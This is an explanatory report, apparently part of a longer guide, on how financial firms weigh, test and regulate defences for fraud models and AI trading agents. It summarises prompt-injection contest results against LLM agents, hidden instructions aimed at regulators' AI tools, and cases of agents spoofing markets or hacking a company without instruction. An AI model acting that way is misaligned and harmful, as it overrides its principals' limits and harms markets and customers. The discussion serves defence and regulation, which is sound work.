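### Losses the firm could not survive

Suppose the broker has $25 million of capital, and each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a false story during a market crash will make its trading agent lose $40 million. This adds $40,000 to the expected yearly loss. The cap on news trades would prevent $30,000 of that, which raises the cap's net benefit to $120,000 but still leaves it third.

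But this would bankrupt the broker, and the chance of it happening over 20 years is about 2%. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides on financial stability, Danielsson (2026) recommends thinking of financial firms as maximising profits subject to not going bankrupt, a rule that dates from 1952. A broker that followed this rule would install the cap first. Once the chance of ruin was low enough for its owners to accept, it would rank the remaining defences by net benefit.

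Two defences with the same expected benefit can give very different protection from ruin. The cap would cut the $40 million loss to $10 million, which the broker could survive. A filter that stopped 75% of false stories would leave a 1 in 4,000 chance each year of losing the full $40 million.

Past losses may also be a poor guide to the worst case. Danielsson points out that an attack a firm has absorbed many times on calm days may do far more damage in a crisis. Attackers can wait for a crisis, since anyone can see when markets are volatile or banks are struggling to borrow. A firm checking whether it could survive an attack should therefore assume that the attack comes at the worst possible time.

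### Why defences don't simply add up

If two controls stop 80% and 70% of attacks and their failures are independent, an attack has a 20% × 30% = 6% chance of getting past both, so together they stop 94%. If the second control catches only attacks that the first already catches, together they stop 80%.

A control is worth less when existing defences already stop some of the same fraud. Suppose fraud costs a broker $800,000 a year, and a control that would prevent 70% of those losses costs $150,000 a year. By itself, the control would prevent $560,000 of losses. If the broker already has a control that prevents 80% of losses, adding the 70% control would prevent another $112,000 if their failures are independent, and nothing if it catches no additional fraud. In either case, it would cost more than it saves, although it would have been worth buying first. The broker should therefore recalculate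 the benefits of the remaining defences each time it adds one.

Testers can measure how much two controls overlap by trying the attacks that got past the first control on the second. If the first control misses 20 of 100 attacks and the second catches five of those, the two together stop 85%.

False alarms also accumulate. If the two controls separately block 2% and 3% of legitimate payments by mistake, together they will block between 3% and 5%. The broker could instead block a payment only when both controls flag it. If their errors are independent, this would reduce the false-positive rate to 0.06% but stop only 56% of attacks.

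Similar defences are more likely to fail together. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, tested programs that try to remove an attacker's changes from an image before a classifier reads it. Attacks designed without access to the target program still succeeded 80.4% of the time on average, because the attacker could practise on a similar one. That figure applies only to images and one type of defence, so it doesn't show how often two fraud controls would fail together. But it suggests a firm may gain more from combining a filter with a hard limit than from buying two filters.

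Sometimes one defence makes another more valuable. The broker's audits of approved payments would produce better labels for its fraud model. If retraining on those labels prevented 60% of fraud losses instead of 50%, the broker would save another $80,000 a year, and the net benefit of the audits would rise from $7,000 to $87,000.

### Defences that weaken one another

Adding a defence can also make an existing one less effective. For example, in the simulated crashes described earlier, stop-loss sales bypassed the order freeze and drove the price down.

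*Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) identifies two main causes of conflict between machine learning defences. One is that the second defence removes something the first relies on. For example, a firm can plant a harmless backdoor in its model as a watermark, so that it can recognise stolen copies. Adversarial training may then weaken the backdoor and make the watermark harder to detect. The other is that the second defence overwrites the first, as when a firm adjusts a model to treat groups more equally and then retrains the whole model for another purpose.

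Duddu and colleagues turned these causes into a quick check. If both defences act at the same stage, such as during training, the check predicts a conflict when the second one changes the whole model or dataset. If they act at different stages, it predicts a conflict when the first relies on a weakness that the second reduces. On 30 previously untested combinations, the check had a balanced accuracy of 86%, compared with 50% for guessing. A simpler rule, which predicts a conflict only when both defences act at the same stage, scored 36%.

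But a quick check can't replace testing. In *Landseer*, Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) ran more than 700 combinations of defences on a small image classifier. For three of the 15 pairs they compared with earlier research, their results contradicted at least one earlier finding. Duddu and colleagues had classed all three pairs as compatible. Sharma and colleagues also found that some defences strengthened each other, and changing the order of two defences could change how well they worked. They left out defences designed for tables of data, so their results may not carry over to fraud and credit models.

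Defences for language models can conflict in similar ways. In *Defenses at Odds*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied pairs of defences, one after the other, to six small models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each defence aimed to reduce harmful answers, leaks of private information or stereotyping. In 57 of 144 tests, the second defence achieved its aim but weakened the first. On one model, an update that removed private information raised the rate of harmful answers from 46.7% to 51.0% after one kind of safety training, but lowered it from 29.5% to 25.9% after another. Meng and colleagues trained each combination only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

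Defences can also harm the people a model judges. *Amulet* (2025), a software library for testing such side effects, cites research showing that adversarial training can make models less private and less fair. Duddu and colleagues describe a similar problem with removing unusual records to prevent poisoning. People from minority groups are more likely to have records that look unusual, so a lender that removes those records may make its credit model less fair to them.

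Before deploying a new defence, a firm should retest its existing ones with the new one switched on, and subtract the value of any lost protection from the new defence's benefit. For example, a defence with a net benefit of $60,000 isn't worth deploying if it makes the broker's fraud controls stop 10% fewer of the attacks behind its $800,000 yearly loss, because that would cost the broker $80,000.

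### Attackers who change targets

The net benefit formula treats the frequency of each attack as fixed, but attackers who fail at one route may try another. In the invented example, retraining the fraud model stops 1,000 frauds a year. If the thieves steal the same amount another way in 300 of those cases, the broker's net benefit from retraining falls by $120,000, from $220,000 to $100,000, which is less than the second price feed's.

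Researchers model this problem as a security game, in which the defender chooses how to divide its resources and the attacker then chooses the best remaining target. Suppose a bank processes 100 large transfers and 100 medium ones each day, and its investigators can check 80 of the 200. A thief gains $10,000 from a fraudulent large transfer or $6,000 from a medium one, but nothing if the investigators check it.

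| Large transfers checked | Medium transfers checked | Thief's expected gain from a large transfer | Thief's expected gain from a medium transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | $2,000 | $6,000 |
| 50 | 30 | $5,000 | $4,200 |
| 55 | 25 | $4,500 | $4,500 |

If the bank checks only large transfers, the thief will choose a medium one and expect to gain $6,000. The best division is 55 checks on large transfers and 25 on medium ones, which gives the thief an expected gain of $4,500 from either size. Moving any checks from one group to the other would raise the thief's expected gain from the group that lost them. The bank should choose transfers at random within each group so that the thief can't predict which ones it will check.

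This calculation assumes that thieves know roughly how the bank divides its checks and can easily switch between targets. Some attackers can't or won't switch. A thief with stolen cards may not know how to alter a price feed, and someone who spreads false news for political reasons may have no interest in stealing from a bank. Fixing one weakness is less likely to change how often such attackers exploit the others.

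### The Gordon-Loeb limit on spending

Firms also need to decide how much to spend on security in total. In 2002 the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb showed that, under certain conditions, the best amount is never more than about 37% of the expected loss. Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, give the net benefit of spending an amount *z* as

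(*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)) × *p* × *ℓ* − *z*

where *p* is the probability of an attack, *v* the chance that it succeeds without extra spending, *S*(*z*, *v*) the chance that it succeeds after the firm spends *z*, and *ℓ* the loss if it does. The expected loss without extra spending is *D* = *vpℓ*.

The 37% limit is easiest to derive when every extra dollar removes the same percentage of the remaining loss, which is one of the two cases that Gordon and Loeb studied. The firm's total cost is then

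*z* + *D*e^(−*kz*)

where *k* measures how effective the spending is. If *kD* is greater than 1, the total is lowest when *z* = ln(*kD*)/*k*. As a share of the expected loss, this is ln(*kD*)/(*kD*), which reaches its maximum of 1/e, or about 37%, when *kD* = e. If spending is more effective than that, the firm needs less of it. If spending is less effective, it isn't worth buying as much.

The invented broker's four weaknesses have a combined expected loss of $1.42 million a year, so the 37% limit on spending would be about $522,000. The four defences cost $280,000 to run, or $435,000 including false alarms. The broker shouldn't spend another $87,000 just to reach the limit, because it is a maximum and the best amount may be much lower. In one case in *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012), a system that was already hard to breach didn't justify any further spending.

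Gordon and Loeb assumed that extra spending always reduces risk, but by less and less. These assumptions alone don't guarantee the 37% limit. In 2006 Jan Willemson constructed an example in which the best amount to spend could be as high as 50% of the expected loss. *SECAdvisor* (2023), a tool for planning security budgets, relies on a later proof that also requires each extra dollar to remove no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it.

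Many real defences don't meet that condition. Suppose a system for signing price data costs $600,000 and prevents an expected loss of $1 million, but does nothing until it is complete. The firm should buy it, even though it costs 60% of the expected loss. The limit also assumes that the firm finds the best defences for its budget, as *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) points out. A firm that chooses badly could spend well under 37% and still waste most of the money.

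The Gordon-Loeb model also leaves out attackers who adapt. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who decides how much to invest in the attack. In the paper's model, a defender who follows Gordon-Loeb often spends too little, and the best amount to spend can be as high as the entire potential loss.

The original model also doesn't cover when a firm should spend. Callegaro and colleagues extended it to attacks that come in clusters, where each attack makes another more likely for a while. In their simulations, a firm did better by increasing its spending after attacks than by sticking to a fixed plan. A bank could similarly keep extra investigators on call for the weeks after a successful fraud.

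### Severity scores

Security teams often rank software flaws by severity instead of expected loss. The most widely used system, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), rates each flaw from 0 to 10 according to how easily an attacker could exploit it and how much damage that could do. The NVD, the US government's database of software flaws, classes scores below 4.0 as low and scores from 4.0 to 6.9 as medium.

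FIRST, the non-profit that maintains the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), writes in its *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) that the basic score "Measures Severity, not Risk". Firms can adjust the score for known attacks and for their own systems, but even the adjusted score doesn't measure how much money a firm would lose, how much a fix would cost or how many honest customers the fix would block.

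CVSS scores can also be low for serious attacks on LLM agents. In *SkillVetBench* (2026), which examined malicious add-ons for these agents, the average score was 3.57 for prompt injection and 1.84 for exposing private data. False news may not receive a score, because it doesn't exploit a software flaw.

Scoring systems can rate the same threat differently. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) rated threats to LLM systems using CVSS and an older method from OWASP. OWASP's method labelled six of them critical, while CVSS labelled none. Many threats also had tied ratings, which give a firm little help in deciding which to fix first.

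OWASP has since developed a system for AI agents called AIVSS. It released version 0.8 in March 2026, according to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. The formula starts with the CVSS score, *C*, and adds to it for features that make an agent more dangerous:

score = (*C* + (10 − *C*) × *F*/10 × *T*) × *M*

*F* is the sum of ten ratings, each 0, 0.5 or 1, for features such as autonomy, memory and access to tools. *T* ranges from 0.5 for a theoretical attack to 1 for one that criminals already use. *M* is 1 if the firm has weak defences or none, and 0.67 if it has strong ones.

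Suppose a prompt-injection flaw has a CVSS score of 3.6, the agent's ratings add up to 7, and researchers have demonstrated the attack, which makes *T* 0.97. The AIVSS score is 7.9 (high). Strong defences would lower it to 5.3 (medium). If the firm instead restricted the agent so that its ratings added up to 3.5, the score would be 5.8. OWASP recommends restricting the agent in cases like this, where most of the score comes from what the agent can do rather than from the flaw.

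AIVSS still can't replace a dollar estimate. Even a hard limit that prevented 90% of losses could lower the score by at most 33%. OWASP calls the 33% figure provisional and warns that differences between scores don't correspond to differences in financial loss. Severity scores are more useful for quickly sorting hundreds of software flaws, while the net benefit formula is better for choosing between larger investments, such as a second price feed and a new fraud model.

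### When other people bear the loss

A firm that considers only its own losses will spend too little on defences that protect others. Many brokers' terms make the customer bear the risk of an AI agent's bad trades. Suppose the invented broker's customers bear 90% of the losses from false news and would receive 90% of the profits that the cap prevents. The cap then saves the broker $15,000 a year but costs it $24,000, so the broker has no financial reason to install it, even though the net benefit to the broker and its customers together is $90,000.

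Bankruptcy has a similar effect. If the broker loses $40 million but has only $25 million, its customers and lenders may have to bear the other $15 million. The owners therefore have less reason to prevent the largest losses than smaller ones they would pay for in full.

A bank saves money when it blocks a fraud, but if it wrongly blocks someone's rent payment, the customer may bear most of the cost. The bank may then choose a fraud model that blocks too many honest customers. It should include customers' losses in the cost of false alarms, even when it doesn't have to reimburse them.

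Market crashes are an even harder problem because many firms share the losses. Suppose 100 brokers use similar trading agents, and each broker could spend $50,000 a year on controls that would reduce the market's expected crash losses by $200,000. If the brokers share this benefit equally, each broker's controls save it only $2,000, so none will install them. If all 100 did, each would spend $50,000 and save $200,000.

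Gordon, Loeb and colleagues later extended their model to include losses to others. Under the extended model's assumptions, these losses raise the socially best amount of spending by at most 37% of their value, according to *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024). For example, if a broker's weaknesses cost other people $1 million a year, the broker should spend up to about $370,000 more than would be best for it alone.

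Firms might not deploy defences voluntarily. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) argues that the financial system is full of well-resourced firms and people who seek profit without much concern for the social consequences. Regulators can require firms to install certain controls or to compensate customers for losses. Some defences work better, or only work, when someone other than the trading firm provides them.

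| Who should provide the defence | Examples | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The bank or broker | Caps on trades and payments, checks on holdings, audits of training data | It controls the algorithm and its data |
| The exchange | Signed trade reports, spoofing detection, trading pauses | It knows who placed each order and can stop the whole market |
| The data or news vendor | Signed data, disclosure of original sources, fast corrections | One improvement protects all of its customers |
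| The lending platform or price administrator | Manipulation-resistant price formulas, limits on loans | It decides how a price affects everyone who relies on it |
| The regulator | Minimum controls, joint tests of several firms' agents, shared reports of attacks | It can see across firms and make all of them take part |

Vendors need particular attention because so many firms depend on the same few. Danielsson names Bloomberg, LSEG and S&P as data vendors that most financial institutions are likely to share, and expects most to use the same few AI models. An error at one of these companies could mislead many firms at once, however well each firm checks its own systems. A broker can ask a vendor to sign its data or reveal where a story came from, but a regulator or a group of large customers would have more power to insist.

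A regulator that uses the same AI model as the firms it supervises may overlook the same problems they do, and mistake its agreement with them for independent confirmation. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore recommend that regulators use systems from several vendors, trained on different data.

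## Testing, releasing and maintaining defences

A defence that looks worthwhile before release can still block thousands of honest customers on its first day, or fail once attackers learn how it works. A firm can catch many of these problems before they do much harm by giving the defence control gradually.

### A staged release

The firm should decide in advance which results would make it stop, because people who have spent months building a defence may be tempted to explain away a bad result. The table gives a possible sequence for a new fraud filter.

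| Step | What the firm does | What should stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Run in shadow | Lets the filter read real payments and record its decisions without acting on them | It misses payments, responds too slowly or flags far more than it did in testing |
| Measure false positives | Has investigators check a random sample of flagged payments | False alarms would cost more than the filter saves, or fall heavily on one group of customers |
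| Set thresholds | Chooses them on one period's data and checks them on a later period | The false-positive rate rises sharply in the later period |
| Prepare a rollback | Practises returning to the old system | The practice fails or takes too long |
| Release to a small share | Lets the filter act on 1% of customers | It blocks more honest customers than predicted, or weakens an existing defence |
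| Widen | Moves to 5%, 25% and then everyone | Any earlier limit fails, or fraud moves to customers the filter doesn't yet cover |

Suppose a bank handles 100,000 payments a day, and a filter running in shadow mode would have blocked 500 of them. Investigators check a random 200 of these and find that 160 were legitimate. The filter would therefore block about 400 legitimate payments a day, a false-positive rate of about 0.4%. The shadow period should include a payday and a month end, when customers spend differently. A firm testing a trading defence should also replay data from a volatile period, since testing over a few quiet weeks may reveal little.

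To set the threshold, let *p* be the estimated chance that a payment is fraudulent, *L* the loss if it is, and *c* the cost of wrongly blocking it. Blocking is worthwhile when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, or

*p* > *c* / (*L* + *c*)

If a false alarm costs $20, the bank should block a $400 payment when the chance of fraud exceeds 4.8%, and a $2,000 payment when it exceeds 1%. This works only if the model's scores match actual fraud rates, so that about 5% of the payments it scores at 5% are fraudulent. The bank should also add linked payments together, or a thief could split $2,000 into five payments of $400. A false alarm may cost far more than $20 if the bank blocks a deposit on a house, because the cost includes the customer's losses.

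A rollback can make a failure worse. Before its 2012 losses, Knight Capital's staff had installed new code on seven of eight servers. When orders went wrong, they removed the new code from those seven, which set off the old, faulty code there too, according to the US market regulator's 2013 order. A firm should therefore practise its rollback on a copy of the whole system and time it, because a model that can release $500,000 an hour could release $125,000 during a 15-minute rollback.

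The bank should choose customers for the small release at random and keep each one in the same group. If a customer's group could change between payments, a thief could resubmit a payment until it avoided the new filter. If the filter checks 1% of payments and wrongly blocks 0.4% of the legitimate ones, the bank should expect about 40 wrongly blocked payments in ten days. At that rate, the chance of 60 or more is well under 1%, so 60 would be a reasonable point at which to stop the release.

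The same ten days would provide little evidence of how much fraud the filter catches. If 0.1% of payments are fraudulent, the group would contain only about ten frauds. Most of the evidence that the filter stops attacks therefore has to come from deliberate tests. Comparing the two groups can also exaggerate the benefit, because thieves whom the filter blocks may move to customers it doesn't yet protect.

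A bank already under attack may not have time for all these steps. It can start with a simple temporary control, such as a lower payment limit, and set a date for removing it. When a bank urgently needs a model it hasn't finished validating, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) similarly recommends controls such as limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

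### Testing against someone who knows the defence

Suppose a filter stops 98 of 100 known attacks. An attacker who chose one of them at random would have a 2% chance of success, but one who knew how the filter worked would use only the kinds of attack it misses. The 98% figure therefore measures performance on the test set and may be a poor guide to how often the filter would stop a determined attacker.

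Large evaluations of LLM agents have repeatedly found this gap, including the study in which adapted attacks defeated most of twelve published defences. In 2025 Andy Zou and colleagues reported on a public contest that drew 1.8 million prompt injection attempts against 22 agents built on leading models. About 60,000 attempts (3%) succeeded, but nearly all the agents broke their rules on most of the tasks within 10 to 100 attempts. More capable models were not reliably safer, though models released since then may do better.

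A firm should have its defence tested by people who didn't build it, and give them its design, settings and thresholds. The testers should work on an isolated copy that can't reach real accounts or markets, and report how the attack success rate grows with the number of attempts.

Repeating the old attacks after a repair shows only whether the defence now stops those attacks, so the testers also need to look for new ways around it. If they find one that would cost an attacker more than it could earn, the firm may reasonably release the defence anyway. Even if they find none, a more skilled team might, so the firm should keep its hard limits in place.

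### When to test again

A sensible minimum is to run a fixed set of attacks automatically after every change, and a full adaptive test before each major release and at least once a year. Systems that can lose a lot of money quickly need more frequent tests.

Some changes should trigger a test immediately:

- a new model version, including one that a supplier installs
- a new data source, tool or permission
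- a new threshold or a large increase in the money at stake
- a successful attack on the firm or on a similar system
- market conditions outside the range of earlier tests

For example, a firm might have tested its trading agent only on days when prices moved less than 2%. If prices start moving 5% a day, the firm can reduce the agent's position cap until it has tested the agent on data with price moves that large.

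A firm can easily miss a supplier's update to a model. The firm should use a fixed model version where the supplier offers one, and regularly send the model the same test inputs. A sudden change in the answers would suggest that the model or its settings have changed.

### Telling manipulation from drift

A model's performance usually drifts as customers' habits and markets change, even without an attacker. This ordinary drift tends to affect many people and benefit nobody in particular. Manipulation is more likely to involve inputs that are easy to change, new or linked accounts, and someone who profits.

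Suppose a bank reviews payments of $1,000 or more. It normally sees 200 payments a day between $950 and $999, but that number suddenly rises to 600. Inflation would move payments of all sizes, so a cluster just below the threshold is suspicious. It would be more suspicious if most of the payments came from new accounts and went to a few recipients, or if it appeared soon after the bank changed the threshold. But a popular new phone priced at $979 could produce the same cluster, so the bank should check what people were buying.

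A firm using a trading agent can check whether the agent's price feeds disagree, whether a story that prompted the trades has only one origin, and who traded on the other side. None of these signs is conclusive. Until the firm knows the cause, it can preserve the evidence as though an attack had occurred, without treating every customer involved as a suspect.

The firm should also monitor its largest losses and rarest events, which averages can hide.

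### Stopping the system and keeping evidence

Someone with the authority to stop the system should always be on duty, and should not need permission from the people who profit from it. Restarting the system should require a second person. The person on duty also needs enough time to act, so someone watching an agent that makes 1,000 decisions a minute will have to rely on automatic limits.

A service can keep running after its model is stopped. A bank, for example, could return to an older fraud model and review large payments manually, so that most customers could still pay their rent.

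Before repairing anything, the firm should save the inputs as they arrived, the model version, the settings, the decisions and the timestamps. Each log entry can include a hash of the previous entry, so that if someone changes an entry, it no longer matches the hash stored in the next one. Someone who controlled the whole log could recalculate every hash, so the firm should regularly store the latest hash on a separate system.

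An LLM agent's own explanation may not show what caused its decision. Investigators can learn more by replaying the decision several times with the suspicious item and several times without it. They should do this soon, because the supplier may retire the version of the model that made the decision. Records of the agent's decisions may contain customers' personal data, so the firm should restrict who can read them and decide how long to keep them.

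The firm may also have to tell its regulator quickly. US banks have 36 hours to report a serious breach, according to *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* (Pape, 2026). Under DORA, an EU firm must report a major technology incident within four hours of classifying it as major and within 24 hours of discovering it. These rules may not cover a false headline that leads an agent to make bad trades, since no computer has failed and nobody has broken in. A firm should decide beforehand how it would handle such a case, including whether to report it voluntarily.

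### Sharing warnings with other firms

Other firms can use a warning without learning how the sender's model works. A bank could share the recipient's account, the device, the time and the type of attack, but keep its features, thresholds and customers' other payments private. A trading firm could share the origin of a false story without revealing its positions. DORA explicitly allows firms to exchange information about cyber threats within trusted groups, and industry bodies such as FS-ISAC can pass on warnings without naming the sender.

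Replacing account numbers with simple hashes doesn't hide them well. A ten-digit number has only ten billion possible values, so a computer could hash them all and look for a match. Two banks comparing lists of accounts can instead use cryptographic methods that reveal only the accounts on both lists.

Shared warnings can also be wrong, and an attacker could plant false ones to harm a competitor or customer. A warning from another bank should therefore lead to a review rather than an automatic block, and should expire unless someone confirms it. Otherwise, one bank's mistake could shut an honest person out of many banks at once.

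### What US supervisors expect

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced the main US guidance on model risk, which had stood since 2011. The new guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It recommends testing models before use, comparing their predictions with real outcomes, monitoring them as conditions change, and having independent experts challenge them.

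The guidance has three gaps that matter for targeted manipulation. It covers data quality but doesn't mention attackers or deliberately altered inputs. It excludes generative AI and AI agents, which regulators considered too new and fast-changing. It also excludes simple rule-based programs, which could include one like Timber Hill's. The guidance isn't enforceable, but regulators can still act if poor management of model risk makes a bank unsafe or leads it to break the law.

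The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, addressed generative AI and agents in November. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) is a framework for its examiners that uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general. Under the framework, risk depends on what a system could do rather than how sophisticated it is. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents.

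The OCC's framework comes closer to addressing manipulation. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), its cybersecurity controls cover the integrity of data and models, and treat an agent's permissions and tools as things an attacker could exploit. For more consequential uses, a bank may also document and test how it would detect a failure, suspend the system and recover. The framework creates no new requirements.

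The Treasury-backed Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework offers more detailed guidance. The US Treasury describes it as adapting NIST's general AI framework to financial firms. According to Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions*, it has 230 control objectives, grouped so that firms can add controls as they use more AI. The NIST framework is voluntary and lists adversarial examples and data poisoning as common security concerns. Grant Thornton also lists a companion document on AI-enabled fraud, which includes incident response and reporting.

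Banks may face questions about AI even where the guidance doesn't bind them. Regulators had begun asking about it in routine examinations by June, according to *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026). *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, now have a set of AI questions and risk tiers for their examiners. State attorneys general want Congress to go further, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026).

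### The EU, the UK and Singapore

DORA is binding, and besides the penetration tests described earlier, it requires financial firms to manage technology risks, report incidents and control their dependence on suppliers. Neither these requirements nor its testing rules specifically address manipulation through a model's ordinary inputs.

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, and requires high-risk systems to resist attacks such as data poisoning and adversarial examples. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them until 2 December 2027. The high-risk category excludes systems for detecting financial fraud and doesn't list trading systems, so the EU rule that deals most directly with manipulation won't cover two of the most obvious targets.

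The UK relies mainly on its existing financial rules instead of a separate set for AI. Since May 2024, the Prudential Regulation Authority has expected banks that use approved internal models for their capital requirements to follow five principles of model risk management. These cover identifying, governing, developing and independently validating models, and limiting the remaining risk. A bank could include adversarial tests in its validation, though none of the principles is specifically about attackers.

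Singapore issued guidelines on AI risk in October 2026. Hogan Lovells notes that security vulnerabilities were among the concerns behind the draft. The guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. This scope avoids the gap that the US guidance leaves for agents. Firms have until 7 October 2027 to meet the expectations on oversight and risk management, but they have almost two years, until 7 October 2028, to meet those on controls throughout a system's life.

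### Depending on outside model suppliers

The Federal Reserve's guidance recommends that banks validate the models they buy and monitor the results, even when they cannot see the supplier's code, training data or methods. Banks should also ask suppliers for notice of changes, prompt warnings about attacks and enough access to run their own tests.

The bank should then find out which company's model each product uses. A bank that buys a fraud tool from one firm and a customer-service agent from another may depend on the same AI developer for both. A backup from a third firm wouldn't help if it used that developer's model too. For critical decisions, a safer backup is a simple model or set of rules that the bank can run itself. The bank should practise switching to this backup.

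A failure at a shared supplier can spread widely. In July 2024, a faulty update caused a worldwide computer outage that cost about $5.4 billion, a figure cited in *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (Randall, 2026).

Regulators are starting to supervise suppliers directly. In November 2025, EU authorities designated 19 technology companies as critical under DORA, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. The authorities can investigate and inspect these companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list, but Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials said on 2 December 2026 that specialist AI developers would probably qualify in future. The officials gave no timetable. Financial firms remain responsible for the risks from their suppliers, whether or not those suppliers are designated.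 In the US, the OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) lists proposed guidance on suppliers, published for comment in September.

### Regulators' own AI tools

*Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, 2026) reports that regulators also use AI to monitor firms' exposures and communications. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority is considering agents that would help staff review cases and find gaps in intelligence. Its chief executive would leave difficult judgements to human specialists (*U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews*, EconoTimes, 2026).

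Regulators' tools could also become targets. A manipulator might disguise orders to evade a surveillance model, or hide instructions in a document that a regulator's AI agent will read. Like firms, regulators therefore need adaptive tests, records of where their data came from, and random checks of the cases their tools dismiss.

### Manipulation that nobody intended

An agent might manipulate a market without being told to. Suppose a firm instructs an agent only to make a profit, and the agent learns that placing large orders and then cancelling them moves prices in its favour. US law on spoofing requires intent to cancel the order before it is executed, and securities fraud requires scienter, a guilty state of mind. The firm's staff may have had neither.

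In *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, Davis Polk lawyer Joseph Hall discusses an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company without human instruction. He asks how regulators could respond to a similar attack in the securities markets, and what could replace scienter if no person is behind a financial crime.

Existing law covers part of this gap. US regulators can penalise a broker for poor supervision or missing controls without proving that anyone meant to manipulate the market. If a firm learns what its agent is doing and lets it continue, a court may also find that the firm's staff acted recklessly or intentionally. The EU's definition of market manipulation includes orders that are likely to give misleading signals, whether or not the trader intended this, although criminal penalties generally require intent.

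One alternative is to hold firms liable for any manipulation by their agents. That would give them a strong reason to prevent it, but it could punish honest market makers for price effects they couldn't foresee. Another is to hold firms liable only if they failed to take reasonable care. A regulator could then examine whether the firm had tested the agent for manipulative strategies, monitored its orders and stopped it after the first warning. This would be fairer to careful firms, but victims might go uncompensated when an agent caused harm that reasonable tests had missed. Regulators could address that by making even careful firms give up their profits from such trades.
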